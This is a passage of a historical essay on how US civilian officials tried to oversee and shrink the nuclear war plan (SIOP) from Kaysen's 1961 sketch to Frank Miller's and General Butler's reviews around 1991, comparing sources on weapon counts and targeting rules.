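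Kaysen himself pointed out several weak assumptions. He called the 25 percent loss rate "quite arbitrary". It allowed for bombers that turned back or crashed while flying low, but not for any that Soviet defenses shot down, because he relied on an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could do little against aircraft at very low altitude. The bombers also had to cross the border undetected and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He did not know exactly how many missile sites there were, and Soviet bombers might have moved to other bases.

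The arithmetic has another weakness that he did not mention. If 55 bombers set out and a quarter are lost, about 41 arrive on average, but those 41 are unlikely to cover all 41 routes. The 14 spare bombers can back up only 14 of the routes. If each bomber independently has a one-in-four chance of failing, about 10 of the 62 first-wave targets escape on average, even if every spare accompanies a bomber that has two targets. A spare could take over from a bomber that failed to leave the ground, but could not easily replace one that crashed deep inside the Soviet Union.

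Those ten targets matter because Kaysen also calculated that a few megatons on American cities could kill between five and 13 million people. Sending two bombers on every route would leave about four targets intact on average, though a larger raid would be easier to detect. It would take 82 aircraft, still less than 4 percent of the bombers and missiles in SIOP-62. Kaysen's claim that such an attack could be small is therefore much better supported than his claim that it had a fair chance of success.

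His plan also had a different purpose from SIOP-62, which had to work as retaliation and destroy cities and industry. Comparing their sizes showed how much of SIOP-62's size came from its guidance, which the President could change, but could not show that the planners had used more weapons than that guidance required.

Kaysen presented the sketch as preliminary and attached a draft order for a proper study. The study would include aim points, weapons, expected damage and the planners' confidence in each result. He wanted a progress report by 25 September. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called his work "really a back of the envelope calculation" and said McNamara's staff had later refined it.

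Some of Kaysen's White House colleagues objected to the exercise itself, arguing, he recalled, that making a plan is the first step toward using it. He thought they had a point, but replied that having only an enormous plan might make an enormous attack more likely. Both dangers were real. Keeping a rival plan for a surprise nuclear attack is riskier than keeping a second opinion about bomber losses, and an official who asks for a rival plan should say whether it is for comparison or for use.

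Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, found that Taylor gave President Kennedy a summary of Kaysen's sketch on 19 September. The same day, Taylor sent General Lemnitzer, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of questions, including whether an attack could spare China or the cities and whether SIOP-62 destroyed some targets more than once. Power met Kennedy the next day, but the brief surviving record contains little about those questions.

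Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence." The commanders in Omaha had used the same low standard, but Lemnitzer applied it with an alternative in front of him. He did give one substantial reason for keeping the plan rigid, which was that forces unable to survive a Soviet attack had to be used quickly, leaving little room for choice. He expected SIOP-63 to be more flexible. Burr reads the letter as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal, which left Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack.

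### A reconstruction from public data

Forty years later, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organization, spent more than two years rebuilding part of the war plan without official access. For *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues combined satellite images, census figures, weather records, arms control data and declassified documents in mapping software that ran on personal computers. Their database had almost 7,000 possible targets in Russia.

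McKinzie and colleagues simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces with about 1,300 warheads and estimated that it would kill 8 to 12 million people. They repeated the calculation for the winds of different months and for different amounts of shelter, so readers could see how much each affected the death toll. They reported that at Senate hearings the year before, the officials in charge of the real plan had refused to say how many civilians it would kill, even in closed session.

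The reconstruction could not show what the real plan contained. McKinzie and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated attack differed from the official option it was meant to approximate. The government classified its estimates of missile accuracy, so NRDC used figures from unclassified studies. NRDC also left the timing of thousands of explosions for a later phase of the project. A military planner could have rejected almost any number in the report by saying that the classified figure was different.

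Some findings depend very little on the secret numbers. Most of the danger to civilians came from fallout, because many warheads would explode on the ground. A somewhat more accurate missile would produce about as much fallout as a less accurate one of the same yield. The finding about fallout would be badly wrong only if the real plan used far fewer warheads, used much smaller ones, or exploded many more of them in the air.

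McKinzie and colleagues went further and argued that the United States, which then had more than 7,000 strategic warheads, could manage with a stockpile in the hundreds. Their model could not show that this would be enough, because that depended on the aim of the plan. By their own account, other official options added conventional forces, leaders and industry to the target list, and the model could not determine whether the country needed to be able to destroy those too.

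NRDC wanted the SIOP abolished, so it had as much of a stake in the result as the Navy had in 1961. But it published its methods, including the equations for weapons effects, so anyone who suspected bias could check them. Nobody outside the government could check the Navy's simulation.

Even the few officials who could see the real plan often learned little about it. General Lee Butler, who commanded the planning organization at the end of the Cold War, said that briefers reduced about a million lines of computer code to between 60 and 100 slides and showed them in about an hour. NRDC's press release *Report Finds Current U.S. Nuclear War Plan Main Barrier to Reducing Stockpiles* (2001) urged the public to demand explanations from these officials. The officials could have used the reconstruction themselves, by asking the planners for their own estimate of the deaths and having them explain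 every large difference between that estimate and the reconstruction's.

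## Check that new instructions change the plan

Officials who could not recalculate the plan could still rewrite its guidance. Robert McNamara tried this in 1961, and the Nixon, Carter and Reagan administrations tried it later. For most of that time, new guidance changed how planners divided up the attack much more than it changed the attack's size.

### What McNamara asked for

In May 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent the main commanders a memorandum from McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. According to Burr, Ellsberg had drafted it. McNamara and Gilpatric wanted to be able to hold forces in reserve, avoid cities and government centers, and spare whole countries. McNamara reasoned that if the United States spared Soviet cities at first, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones.

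The commanders agreed that the plan needed more flexibility, but said their forces could not yet avoid cities. Strategic Air Command's history reports that Power and the Chiefs also listed the flexibility they already had. A president could exempt a country or recall bombers after launch, and most missiles had two possible targets, but none of this allowed the President to order a small attack on the Soviet Union.

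In February 1961 Power told the Chiefs that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan. In July he proposed to go ahead with it if nothing new arrived by 1 August. The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October.

### Three tasks and five options

The guidance for SIOP-63 sorted targets into three tasks. Task I covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces. Task II covered other military targets outside major cities. Task III covered military targets inside cities, along with critical industry and government controls. In Tasks I and II, the planners had to try to limit harm to people and industry. The President could choose among five combinations.

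| Option | When the United States would use it | Tasks carried out at once |
|---|---|---|
| I | Before an enemy attack, on unmistakable warning that one was coming | I |
| II | The same | I and II |
| III | In retaliation, on warning of a surprise attack | I |
| IV | The same | I and II |
| V | The same | I, II and III |

Under any option, the President could also spare China or any of the Soviet Union's allies.

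Other clauses governed the size of the attack. The planners had to reach a 90 percent expectancy of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other targets tied to nuclear forces. They also had to set aside enough weapons for Task III to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. They could accept less damage if forces were short and aim for more if forces allowed. The Chiefs set no maximum and told the planners to use the available forces to "maximize the achievement of the objectives". If the options conflicted, the planners had to favor Option V, the largest.

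The planners then spent two months working out what the general statements in the text meant. They reached agreement in their policy committee and at a five-day conference with the commands in Omaha. The history does not mention anyone from McNamara's office taking part. By January 1962 the planners were working from their own interpretation of the guidance. An overseer should ask for that interpretation in writing, with numbers, before the planners start assigning weapons. For example, "every effort" to protect civilians could become a limit on the size of weapons used near towns.

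### How a plan can obey every clause and miss the purpose

SIOP-63 took effect with 3,419 weapons from the committed forces, nearly the same as the 3,423 in Kaysen's summary of SIOP-62. The two counts may not cover quite the same forces, and Options I to IV would have held some weapons back. But the planners expected the total to reach 3,711 by December 1962.

The options could not be very small because they were all parts of one large attack. A Joint Staff study that Taylor (1964) circulated in *Review of the SIOP Guidance* explains how this worked in the next plan. Choosing Option I meant carrying out one task, the planned strikes on nuclear forces, and withholding the rest. The smallest option therefore included every target in that task, each with enough weapons to meet the damage requirement.

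Suppose the task has 600 aim points and each weapon has a 60 percent chance of doing the required damage. Reaching 90 percent takes three weapons per aim point, so the smallest option uses 1,800. Two weapons per aim point would give 84 percent and use 1,200. These figures are invented, but the real option used about 1,750 weapons in 1969, according to the National Security Archive.

The rule favoring Option V could also make the smaller options more destructive. For example, a bomber might be assigned an airfield near a town under Option I and a city under Option V. A small bomb would suit the airfield and a large one the city, but the crew cannot change the bomb after takeoff, so a planner who follows the rule loads the large one. If Option I is then ordered, the large bomb is used on the airfield and endangers the town, even though the planner has done everything the rule allows to protect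 it.

McNamara needed Soviet leaders to see that the United States was sparing their people. The National Security Archive cites a 1962 estimate that an American attack on both military and city targets would kill 70 million people in the Soviet Union. The Defense Department estimated that attacking only military targets, with weapons exploding on the ground, would kill 55 million. Leaving out the cities would have prevented only about a fifth of the deaths. The difference may have been larger for SIOP-63, since its planners set many weapons to explode higher to reduce fallout, but Soviet leaders could hardly have seen either attack as restrained.

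McNamara also needed a reserve to threaten the cities he had spared, and a way to control it. The United States had so few missiles in 1962 that the planners needed them all at the start and used some of the aircraft as the protected reserve. Vice Admiral Parker, the staff's deputy director until January 1962, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack.

The head of the Chiefs' liaison group in Omaha nevertheless told them that SIOP-63 "achieves the objectives of the Guidance". The Chiefs and McNamara accepted the plan without revision, though McNamara's briefing covered only part of it. SAC's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, but a plan could have that many without any of them being small.

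McNamara wanted to destroy the bombers that threatened American cities and also to show restraint, but beyond some point these goals conflicted. The guidance left the planners to choose between them, and its only rule for choosing favored the largest attack. He could have made the choice himself by requiring a result that SIOP-62 could not produce, such as an attack on Soviet nuclear forces that used no more than 500 weapons and killed no more than a stated number of people. The planners would then have had to meet those limits or explain what they would have to leave standing.

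### The review of 1964

Taylor, who had succeeded Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered the Joint Staff's study after he and McNamara met the planners in Omaha in October 1963. The study covered only the wording of the guidance for SIOP-64, not what the planners had done with it.

The Joint Staff argued for broad wording and had a good example in SIOP-64. The Chiefs had written its guidance expecting missiles to be more reliable than the planners eventually assumed, so stricter demands might have been impossible to meet. But broader instructions also make it harder to show that anyone has disobeyed them.

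The Joint Staff kept the 90 percent goal for nearly all targets. The Chiefs' guidance also finally set a ceiling, saying that damage expectancy at any one aim point "should not exceed 95%", but it exempted the highest-priority targets, which were likely to receive the most weapons. The National Security Archive reads the exception as a 95 percent requirement for those targets, and the Joint Staff discussed it in much the same way. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of success, raising the goal from 90 to 95 percent requires a fourth weapon on every target. The Joint Staff doubted that this was economical and recommended more specific instructions, but did not say what they should be.

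Among other questions, the Joint Staff had to consider whether killing a factory's workers might stop production without severe damage to the building. This grim question might have led to fewer weapons, since it resembled Burke's complaint about the damage criteria. The Joint Staff answered most of the other questions individually but did not answer this one.

The case of China shows how a goal can be changed to fit a plan. Destroying 70 percent of China's industrial floor space would have meant attacking 50 cities, but SIOP-64 attacked about 30. The Joint Staff found that a goal of 50 percent would require only 30 cities, and that by this standard the existing plan would already destroy China as a "viable nation". There was a practical reason to stop there, because each weapon beyond the 30 largest cities achieved much less. But once officials have lowered a goal to match a plan, meeting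 that goal is no evidence that the plan is right.

### Nixon's search for smaller attacks

President Nixon received his first briefing on the plan on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. It startled him and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who thought nobody would believe a threat to carry out such attacks. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the size of each option as it stood two years later.

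| Option in 1971 | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Striking first | Nuclear forces and other military | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Striking first | Nuclear forces, other military and cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliation | Nuclear forces and other military | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliation | Nuclear forces, other military and cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

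The smallest attack used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. There were still five options, so an official who only counted them would have noticed no change. But retaliation against nuclear forces alone had been removed, and a first strike on everything had been added.

Kissinger's early requests achieved little. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. That July he ordered a Pentagon study of how American forces would respond to limited Soviet attacks, but the order did not mention the SIOP or ask for smaller options. After he flew to Omaha for briefings in March 1970, SAC's commander reported that certain aspects of the plan "were deliberately not gone into."

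Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, made more progress in January 1972 by appointing a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1972) summarizes its work. The panel concluded that in an all-out war, attacking Soviet nuclear forces could not reliably reduce the damage to American cities by much. That undercut the main reason for making even the smallest option so large. The panel wanted to give first priority to keeping a nuclear war limited. It proposed three kinds of options: major options like the existing ones, selected options against particular regions or kinds of target, and small limited options, some of them improvised.

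The panel also found that, under the SIOP, the United States could not attack China without also attacking the Soviet Union. In 1964 the Joint Staff had assured Taylor that it could. The planners may have changed the plan after that, or the assurance may have been wrong. Either way, officials needed to check the current plan rather than rely on an old description of it.

The panel's most useful proposal was to test the new guidance before issuing it. Military and civilian staff would draft approximate plans from it, using the forces expected in fiscal year 1974. The panel would check whether those plans achieved the objectives and recommend changes to the guidance if they did not. Only then would the Secretary make the guidance official. While the wording was still easy to change, this test could have shown how many weapons the planners thought a "limited" attack required.

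The panel hoped to finish by December 1972, but the work took much longer. In April 1973 SAC's commander, General John Meyer, discussed attack options his officers were studying for "illustrative purposes". He said designing real options would require a presidential directive. In August Kissinger told the Chiefs to start planning as though Nixon had already signed a directive, and the director of the Joint Staff replied that the work could take two years.

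Nixon signed the directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), on 17 January 1974. It called for a wide range of limited options that would show seriousness and restraint. James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, issued the Pentagon's guidance in April. According to Burr, it gave detailed instructions for the major and selected options but described the limited ones only in general terms. For the larger attacks, it allowed damage expectancies of 90 percent and sometimes more, and required moderate damage to about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy.

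That same year the Chiefs showed Kissinger a limited option for responding to a Soviet invasion of Iran, which would have fired 200 nuclear weapons at military targets in the southern Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility* reports that Kissinger screamed, "Are you out of your minds? This is a limited option?" The Chiefs could have answered that it was one-sixteenth the size of the smallest SIOP attack in 1971, but Meyer had doubted that Soviet leaders would regard anything beyond a few missiles as limited. An instruction to plan a "limited" attack needs to specify a number, or at least who must recognize the attack as limited.

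The next plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. President Carter's directive of July 1980 replaced Nixon's and provided for a longer nuclear war. His administration also put less emphasis on destroying the industries the Soviet Union would need to recover. The Reagan administration, which spoke of "prevailing" in a nuclear war, issued its own directive in 1981.

Burr writes that usable limited options arrived in the late 1970s and early 1980s, roughly a decade after Nixon's first briefing, but they may have come even later. In *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, a review of Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb*, Tannenwald (2020) writes that SAC did not follow the guidance for limited options even when it existed, and that Frank Miller, a Pentagon civilian, later discovered that such options were missing from the plan.

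### How more targets led to more weapons

Tannenwald writes that General Jack Chain, SAC's commander, told Congress in 1990 that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. Kaplan tells the same story in an interview carried by WKAR but dates it to the 1980s.

The number of targets does not determine the number of weapons. SIOP-62 used about 0.92 weapons per installation, and the largest attack in 1971 used about 0.65. At those rates, 10,000 targets would take about 9,200 or 6,500 weapons. An overseer who accepted Chain's one-for-one rule would have missed the decisions about grouping and damage that account for such differences.

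The number of targets also changed. McKinzie and colleagues put the national target base, the list planners used to build the SIOP, at 16,000 in 1985 and 12,500 in 1991. By Chain's rule, the country would have needed 16,000 weapons in 1985 and 3,500 fewer in 1991. In April 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* gave a narrower count of about 8,500 Soviet-bloc targets, which some 12,000 weapons would strike in an all-out war.

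Targets and weapons could each justify more of the other. When intelligence officers found another missile site, the guidance required a high chance of destroying it, so the planners needed more weapons. Once those weapons were available, the planners had to use them in the plan. If the important targets already had enough weapons, the planners could add less important targets, and the longer list supported the next request for weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon had expanded the target list for decades to keep pace with warhead production. Even after the two earlier cuts in the number of targets, the planners quickly assigned new targets to new weapons.

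Admiral Roy Johnson, who succeeded Parker as the staff's deputy director, thought SAC benefited from this. He recalled in 1980 that overkill "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson was a Navy officer describing a rival service, and some of the growth happened because the Soviet Union was building more missiles. But planners also added targets because they had weapons to spare.

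To test whether targets were added to justify weapons, a reviewer can ask whether each target entered the plan before or after the weapon assigned to it. The reviewer can also ask which targets the planners would drop if they lost a tenth of their weapons. If the plan would still meet every goal in the guidance without those targets, they were a poor argument for having the weapons.

According to Tannenwald, McNamara gave up on a strategy of attacking Soviet missiles instead of cities when he realized that the Joint Chiefs would use it to ask for more weapons. He settled on 1,000 long-range land-based missiles, which was still more than he thought necessary. Limiting purchases slowed the growth of the arsenal but did not change the planners' instructions.

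### Whether leaders got what they asked for

The Joint Chiefs and McNamara share responsibility for this with the planners. The Joint Chiefs wrote the 90 percent requirement, the instruction to use the available forces and the rule favoring Option V, and the planners obeyed. McNamara accepted the result and praised Power's staff. Kaplan's account may lead readers to blame only the planners, because his sympathies, as Tannenwald notes, are clearly with the civilians.

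Some leaders also wanted heavy destruction. In 1964 Taylor asked whether the planners should direct more effort at cities and industry. One of his questions to the Joint Staff was whether Task III should aim for "a maximization of population casualties". McNamara's standard for deterrence, which he called assured destruction, was the ability to kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He wanted fewer weapons than the SIOP used, but he was not asking for a plan that would spare Soviet society in every case.

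Those who resisted limited options in the 1970s had reasonable arguments too. A Pentagon study for Kissinger found that American command centers were too vulnerable and not capable enough to run a limited nuclear war. State Department staff warned him that limited options could make leaders overconfident about controlling such a war. Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger asked him in July 1970 to order a study of the SIOP.

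This explanation fits the record of the early 1960s better than disobedience does. The leaders asked for both restraint and near-certain destruction in the same document, and the planners met the requirement for destruction, which was stated in numbers. The explanation fits less well after 1974, when a president had asked in writing for limited options and SAC reportedly did not provide them.

McNamara later conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives." He believed that he and the President could have cut back the attack themselves in a crisis. But the Foster panel estimated that preparing a new attack option from scratch could take days or weeks, while a president might need one within minutes.

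## Review the plan item by item, with authority to change it

Frank Miller, a civilian in the Secretary of Defense's office, led the challenge that finally worked. Between November 1989 and the spring of 1991, his small team went through the SIOP target by target and found that the existing guidance required about half the weapons the United States had.

Most of the official records are still secret, and the fullest accounts depend on people who took part. Burr relies on a chapter Miller contributed to General Lee Butler's memoirs. Kaplan interviewed former officials for *The Bomb*.

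### How Miller got to see the plan

By 1982 Miller ran strategic policy in the Secretary's office and was starting to notice that the war plan did not match presidential directives. In NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, Kaplan explains that Miller attended SAC's briefings and did not see the limited options that secretaries of defense had been requesting since Kennedy's time. The briefings made him suspicious, but he needed the planners' data to prove anything.

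A man named Ohlert, who knew how the planners worked, told him what to look for. According to Ohlert's account in Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, a blog post with long extracts from Kaplan's book, the planners ignored the secretaries' directives and had thoroughly prepared only the largest option. Their option for sparing cities exempted only 24. They also defined each "urban area" as a circle containing 95 percent of the city's people, so they could still attack factories and government buildings outside the circle. A president who asked whether he could spare the cities would have heard that he could, so to learn about these limits he would have had to ask which cities were exempt and how the planners drew their boundaries.

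By late 1986 Miller had assembled a group of analysts and obtained targeting data that civilians had never seen. The group found no truly limited options. To decide what "limited" should mean, Miller asked the Defense Intelligence Agency how many incoming objects Soviet radar could track before they merged into a blur, and was told 200. The smallest attack in the plan used nearly 1,000 missiles, according to Kaplan, so Soviet officers could not have distinguished it from an all-out attack.

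Kaplan may mean 1,000 warheads rather than missiles, since GAO counted only 1,592 American long-range ballistic missiles in 1991, and 1,000 would have been more than 60 percent of those. Either way, Miller had found a number that officials could put into an instruction, and Nixon's directive on limited options had lacked such a number.

The "limited" attacks also combined land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, because each part of the force had demanded a role. The first missiles would have landed within half an hour and the bombers would have arrived hours later. Even if Soviet leaders had recognized the first wave as limited, they would have seen the attack continue for much of the day.

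Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, supported Miller's group, which wrote guidance for a real option to spare cities and for a new set of limited attacks. Weinberger signed new targeting guidance in October 1987. By then Miller had corrected some of the instructions but had not yet examined how many weapons the planners assigned to each target.

That work began in November 1989, when Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a major review. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. A former senior military official told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders had asked for it because the nuclear forces had "taken on a life of their own". Kaplan, however, describes officers on the Joint Staff fiercely resisting Miller's questions. Both accounts could be true, since military leaders may have wanted a review that their subordinates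 tried to obstruct.

Cheney's order gave the team authority, but they still needed to know how the planners made their calculations, and they found out partly by luck. The planning staff had lent Miller's office a lieutenant colonel, whom some suspected of being sent to watch Miller. The officer gave Miller a copy of the "Blue Book", the manual that set out the formulas and assumptions behind the SIOP. It showed how the planners chose the type of weapon for a target and the number needed for a given level of damage. Kistiakowsky had been briefed on the method in 1960, but Miller's team could look up the rules and apply them.

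### What the team asked about each target

The team started with no weapons assigned to any target. For each target, they asked whether the guidance required the United States to destroy it and, if so, how many weapons that would take. They then used the answers to build a second plan, which the critics of 1961 had lacked.

The Soviet Union had an airfield at Tiksi, inside the Arctic Circle, where bombers could land after attacking the United States. Cold and wind made it unusable for more than half the year. The planners had aimed 17 weapons within five miles of it year-round, including three 1.2-megaton missile warheads. They could have answered that a plan that took 18 months to make could not change with the weather. That would have justified keeping the base on the target list all year, but not assigning 17 weapons to a secondary airfield.

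The planners went to a different kind of excess with the Soviet army's tanks. They had aimed at the tanks, the factory that made them, the mill that supplied its steel, the plant that processed the ore and the mine that produced it. Klinger, one of Miller's analysts, asked why they had to destroy the whole chain. An officer replied that if any part survived, the Soviets could rebuild the factory and make more tanks.

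Suppose each attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and the factory cannot get steel or ore anywhere else. Attacking only the factory stops production 80 percent of the time. Adding the steel mill raises this to 96 percent, and adding the ore plant and the mine raises it to 99.8 percent. A reviewer who looks at each site separately sees four attacks, each with an ordinary 80 percent chance of success. The reviewer can see the excess only by asking what the four attacks are meant to achieve together. The officer's argument would be stronger if the factory had other suppliers, but then destroying this mine would achieve even less.

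The planners had assigned 725 weapons to the Soviet transportation network. Klinger traced these to rules that called for attacking every railroad yard above a certain capacity and every railroad bridge above a certain length. Specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the team that these cutoffs had nothing to do with military value. The Soviet army did not use some of the long bridges and large yards, and the planners had left out road bridges. The team had to ask someone who knew how the army moved, because checking the length of each bridge would only have confirmed that the planners had followed their rule.

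They had less success with a missile-defense site near Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. The planners had aimed 69 weapons at its radars, control center and interceptors. The guidance required near-certain destruction, and SAC's intelligence staff believed each interceptor was very likely to shoot down an incoming warhead.

Those two inputs can produce such a number under the formula for several weapons aimed at one target. For a 95 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through, a planner needs five warheads if each has a 50 percent chance, but 69 if each has only about a 4 percent chance. This is only an illustration, because the real site had several parts and the planners' actual figures are secret. All 69 weapons remained in the plan after the review. The team had accepted the guidance and apparently could not overturn the intelligence estimate. Western inspectors later found that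 the system could not have stopped a single warhead.

Klinger also had the Pentagon's graphics department plot every target on a large map, with a circle around each to show the area its weapon would destroy. He drew a 50-mile circle around Moscow and counted 689 weapons inside it. The map required no new intelligence or calculation, but it surprised even Joint Staff officers who had been defending the plan. Each group of planners had worked on its own section, and few people had seen the sections together.

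The most important discovery came from an officer who told Klinger that, under its instructions, the planning staff was not allowed to work out how many weapons the country needed. Navy admirals had insisted on this restriction in 1960 because they feared that the Air Force would use the plan to control the Navy's budget. The staff therefore took all the weapons the commands provided and aimed them at the targets on the list.

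This meant that nobody could defend the size of the attack as what the guidance required, because the planners had never calculated that. The prohibition also did little to protect the Navy. GAO reported that SAC started from the plan's current target list when projecting its future force needs, and the same general headed both SAC and the planning staff.

### Whether the figures agree

Kaplan's interview and book give different versions of some of the review's best-known figures.

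| Figure | Kaplan's interview | Kaplan's book | Los Angeles Times, April 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at Moscow | 500, each of a megaton | 689 within a 50-mile circle, many above a megaton | Not given |
| Weapons aimed at the Arctic base | 17 | 17 | Not given |
| Weapons aimed at the missile-defense site | 69 | 69, before and after the review | Not given |
| Strategic weapons before the review | 12,000 | About 12,000 | About 12,000 |
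| Weapons needed after the review | 5,888 | 5,888 | Not given |
| Weapons needed after further cuts | About 3,000 | 3,500, or 2,200 in a later passage | Not given |

The figure of 689 for Moscow is better because Kaplan explains how Klinger counted it. It covers the city and the surrounding region, and the missile-defense site probably accounted for a tenth of it. The claim in the interview that 500 weapons each yielded a megaton is doubtful, since most American missile warheads were much smaller by then.

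Tannenwald also gives 69 weapons for the missile-defense site, but she was reviewing Kaplan's book, so her figure does not independently confirm his. The Los Angeles Times report is a better check because it appeared as the review was ending and relied on its own sources. It does not mention Tiksi or Sheremetyevo, but it describes the same kinds of excess. Planners had aimed four or more weapons at some command centers, set damage goals unnecessarily high, and targeted reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts.

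The "required" 12,000 was really the number of weapons available. The drop to 5,888 is therefore the difference between what the country had and the first real estimate of what its guidance required. According to the Los Angeles Times, the review removed about 20 percent or more of some 8,500 targets. At the old rate of 1.4 weapons per target, a 20 percent cut would still have left a need for 9,600 weapons. If both accounts are right, most of the reduction came from assigning fewer weapons to the remaining targets.

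The number 5,888 is also close to 6,000, the limit in the arms treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. Kaplan says the team made several compromises and could have cut more with a stricter review. The treaty may have influenced where the team stopped cutting, but the match could be a coincidence, because the treaty's counting rules would have let the United States keep about 9,000 actual weapons.

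Kaplan attributes the next reduction, from 5,888 weapons to 3,500, to the removal of targets in Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times put these at about 1,000, which would account for about 1,400 weapons at the old rate of 1.4 per target. The total reduction was 2,388, so the planners must have made other cuts. Kaplan's interview implies that the Eastern European targets were removed after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, but they were already out of the plan by April of that year.

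The lower totals may be treaty limits rather than results of the review. The 1993 START II treaty allowed each side between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, and a 2002 treaty set an upper limit of 2,200. The cut to 5,888 is the one most clearly tied to the team's work.

### Butler's own review

General Lee Butler took command of SAC in January 1991, when Miller's team had nearly finished. In *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons* (1999), he said that this was the first time in 30 years that he had full access to the war plan. He had lacked that access even in his previous job as director of plans for the Joint Chiefs, when he was responsible for sending the planners their guidance.

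While in Washington, he had still found serious faults in the plan. *On Serendipity, Enlightened Leadership and Persistence*, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's review of his memoirs, describes his astonishment in 1990 that the SIOP did not follow presidential guidance or fit with NATO's plan. Many pilots would have risked their lives to bomb targets that American missiles had already destroyed.

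Others thought they had fixed this problem years earlier. Burr reports that Miller's group had rewritten the guidance to protect those pilots, and a Pentagon official told GAO that a review several years before had eliminated the overlaps. Either someone has the dates wrong or the plan never fully incorporated the correction. An overseer who has won a change should check the next version of the plan, because it may not follow the corrected instructions.

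Butler told his staff that he would look at every target individually. He wanted to know why they had chosen it, what weapon would strike it and what would happen. They were aghast. He reasoned that if there were only one target, he would have to know everything about it, and that a long list did not make him less responsible. He counted 12,500 targets and about 10,000 weapons. At ten minutes per target, the review would have taken a full working year, so he must have spent much less than ten minutes on most of them.

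Butler's figure of 12,500 targets matches the one McKinzie and colleagues gave for 1991. But *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) reports that several years of Pentagon review had already cut the number to about 7,000 by then. Butler may have been counting a broader list or an earlier version of the plan. He said he cut the number of targets by 75 percent, which would leave about 3,100 of the 12,500. If he started from 12,500, his 75 percent probably includes targets that Miller's team had already marked for removal.

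Besides removing targets, Butler withdrew his support for $40 billion worth of new nuclear weapons programs and recommended taking bombers off alert and abolishing SAC. President Bush approved both recommendations. Butler came to doubt the policy itself, whereas Miller's team had asked how to carry it out with fewer weapons.

Butler said officials saw an hour of slides, which allowed less than a third of a second for each of the 12,500 targets. But neither Butler nor Miller's team seems to have needed to read the million lines of code behind the slides. The team found bad rules and absurd results by working from the manual, the list of targets and the weapons assigned to each. They could easily have missed a programming error that changed the results for thousands of targets in plausible-looking ways. They would have needed to test the program separately to find such an error.

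### What auditors learned without access

GAO examined the same planning process in 1991 for two members of Congress. Its auditors acknowledged that, without access to the policy documents or the plan, they had limited ability to verify that the process worked as officials described.

Officials told them that Miller's review had ended in May 1991 and had led to significant changes in the guidance, but gave no details. The Los Angeles Times had reported in April that the team finished in March and sent its work to Cheney, so the May date may be when he approved it.

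Much of GAO's report agrees with what Miller's team found. GAO reported that the planners' main purpose was to make the best use of existing weapons, and that the plan had no required level of damage for each option. Klinger discovered essentially the same thing, that the planners had never worked out how many weapons they needed. GAO presented this as a feature of the process, while Klinger, who had the target list, could see that the process had put 17 weapons on Tiksi.

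The GAO auditors also reported that civilians in the Secretary's office reviewed a summary of the finished plan for compliance with the guidance. A summary could have listed an option for sparing cities without mentioning that the option spared only 24. The Pentagon told the auditors that their draft was factually accurate, apart from a few minor exceptions. That was probably true, but the auditors could check the description only with the people who had supplied it.

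GAO had been asked only for a description, so it cannot be faulted for not doing the job Miller's team was doing. It also recorded that, before changing the guidance, the Secretary's staff discussed the new wording with the planners to learn how they would interpret it and how it would change the plan. McNamara's staff would have benefited from this safeguard in 1961.

### Why this challenge succeeded

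Miller had access, support from the Secretary, years of experience, a narrow question and, eventually, a sympathetic general at SAC. The Cold War was also ending. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the record how much each factor mattered. The record is clearer about what helped the team find the excess than about what persuaded the government to remove it.

Reviewers needed the planners' data to find problems in the plan. Miller examined the same planners' work before and after he obtained their data. At first he could say only that the briefings seemed to lack limited options, but with the data he could say how many missiles the smallest attack used. The auditors, who never got the data, could not produce a single example of excess.

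But many people inside the system had some access and changed very little. One analyst told Klinger, "We've been waiting for you for a long time." Some of the knowledge the team needed was already scattered among people who had no authority to act on it. Cheney's order let the team collect that knowledge and use it to rebuild the plan.

A secretary's signature had not been enough for McNamara, Schlesinger or Brown. Cheney had a staff that could check whether the planners obeyed, and military sources told the Los Angeles Times that he spent enough time on the subject to understand it. Weinberger had also supported Miller and got better guidance, but no large cut in weapons. Cheney's broader order, the Blue Book or the changed politics of 1989 could explain the difference, but the available evidence does not show which of them mattered.

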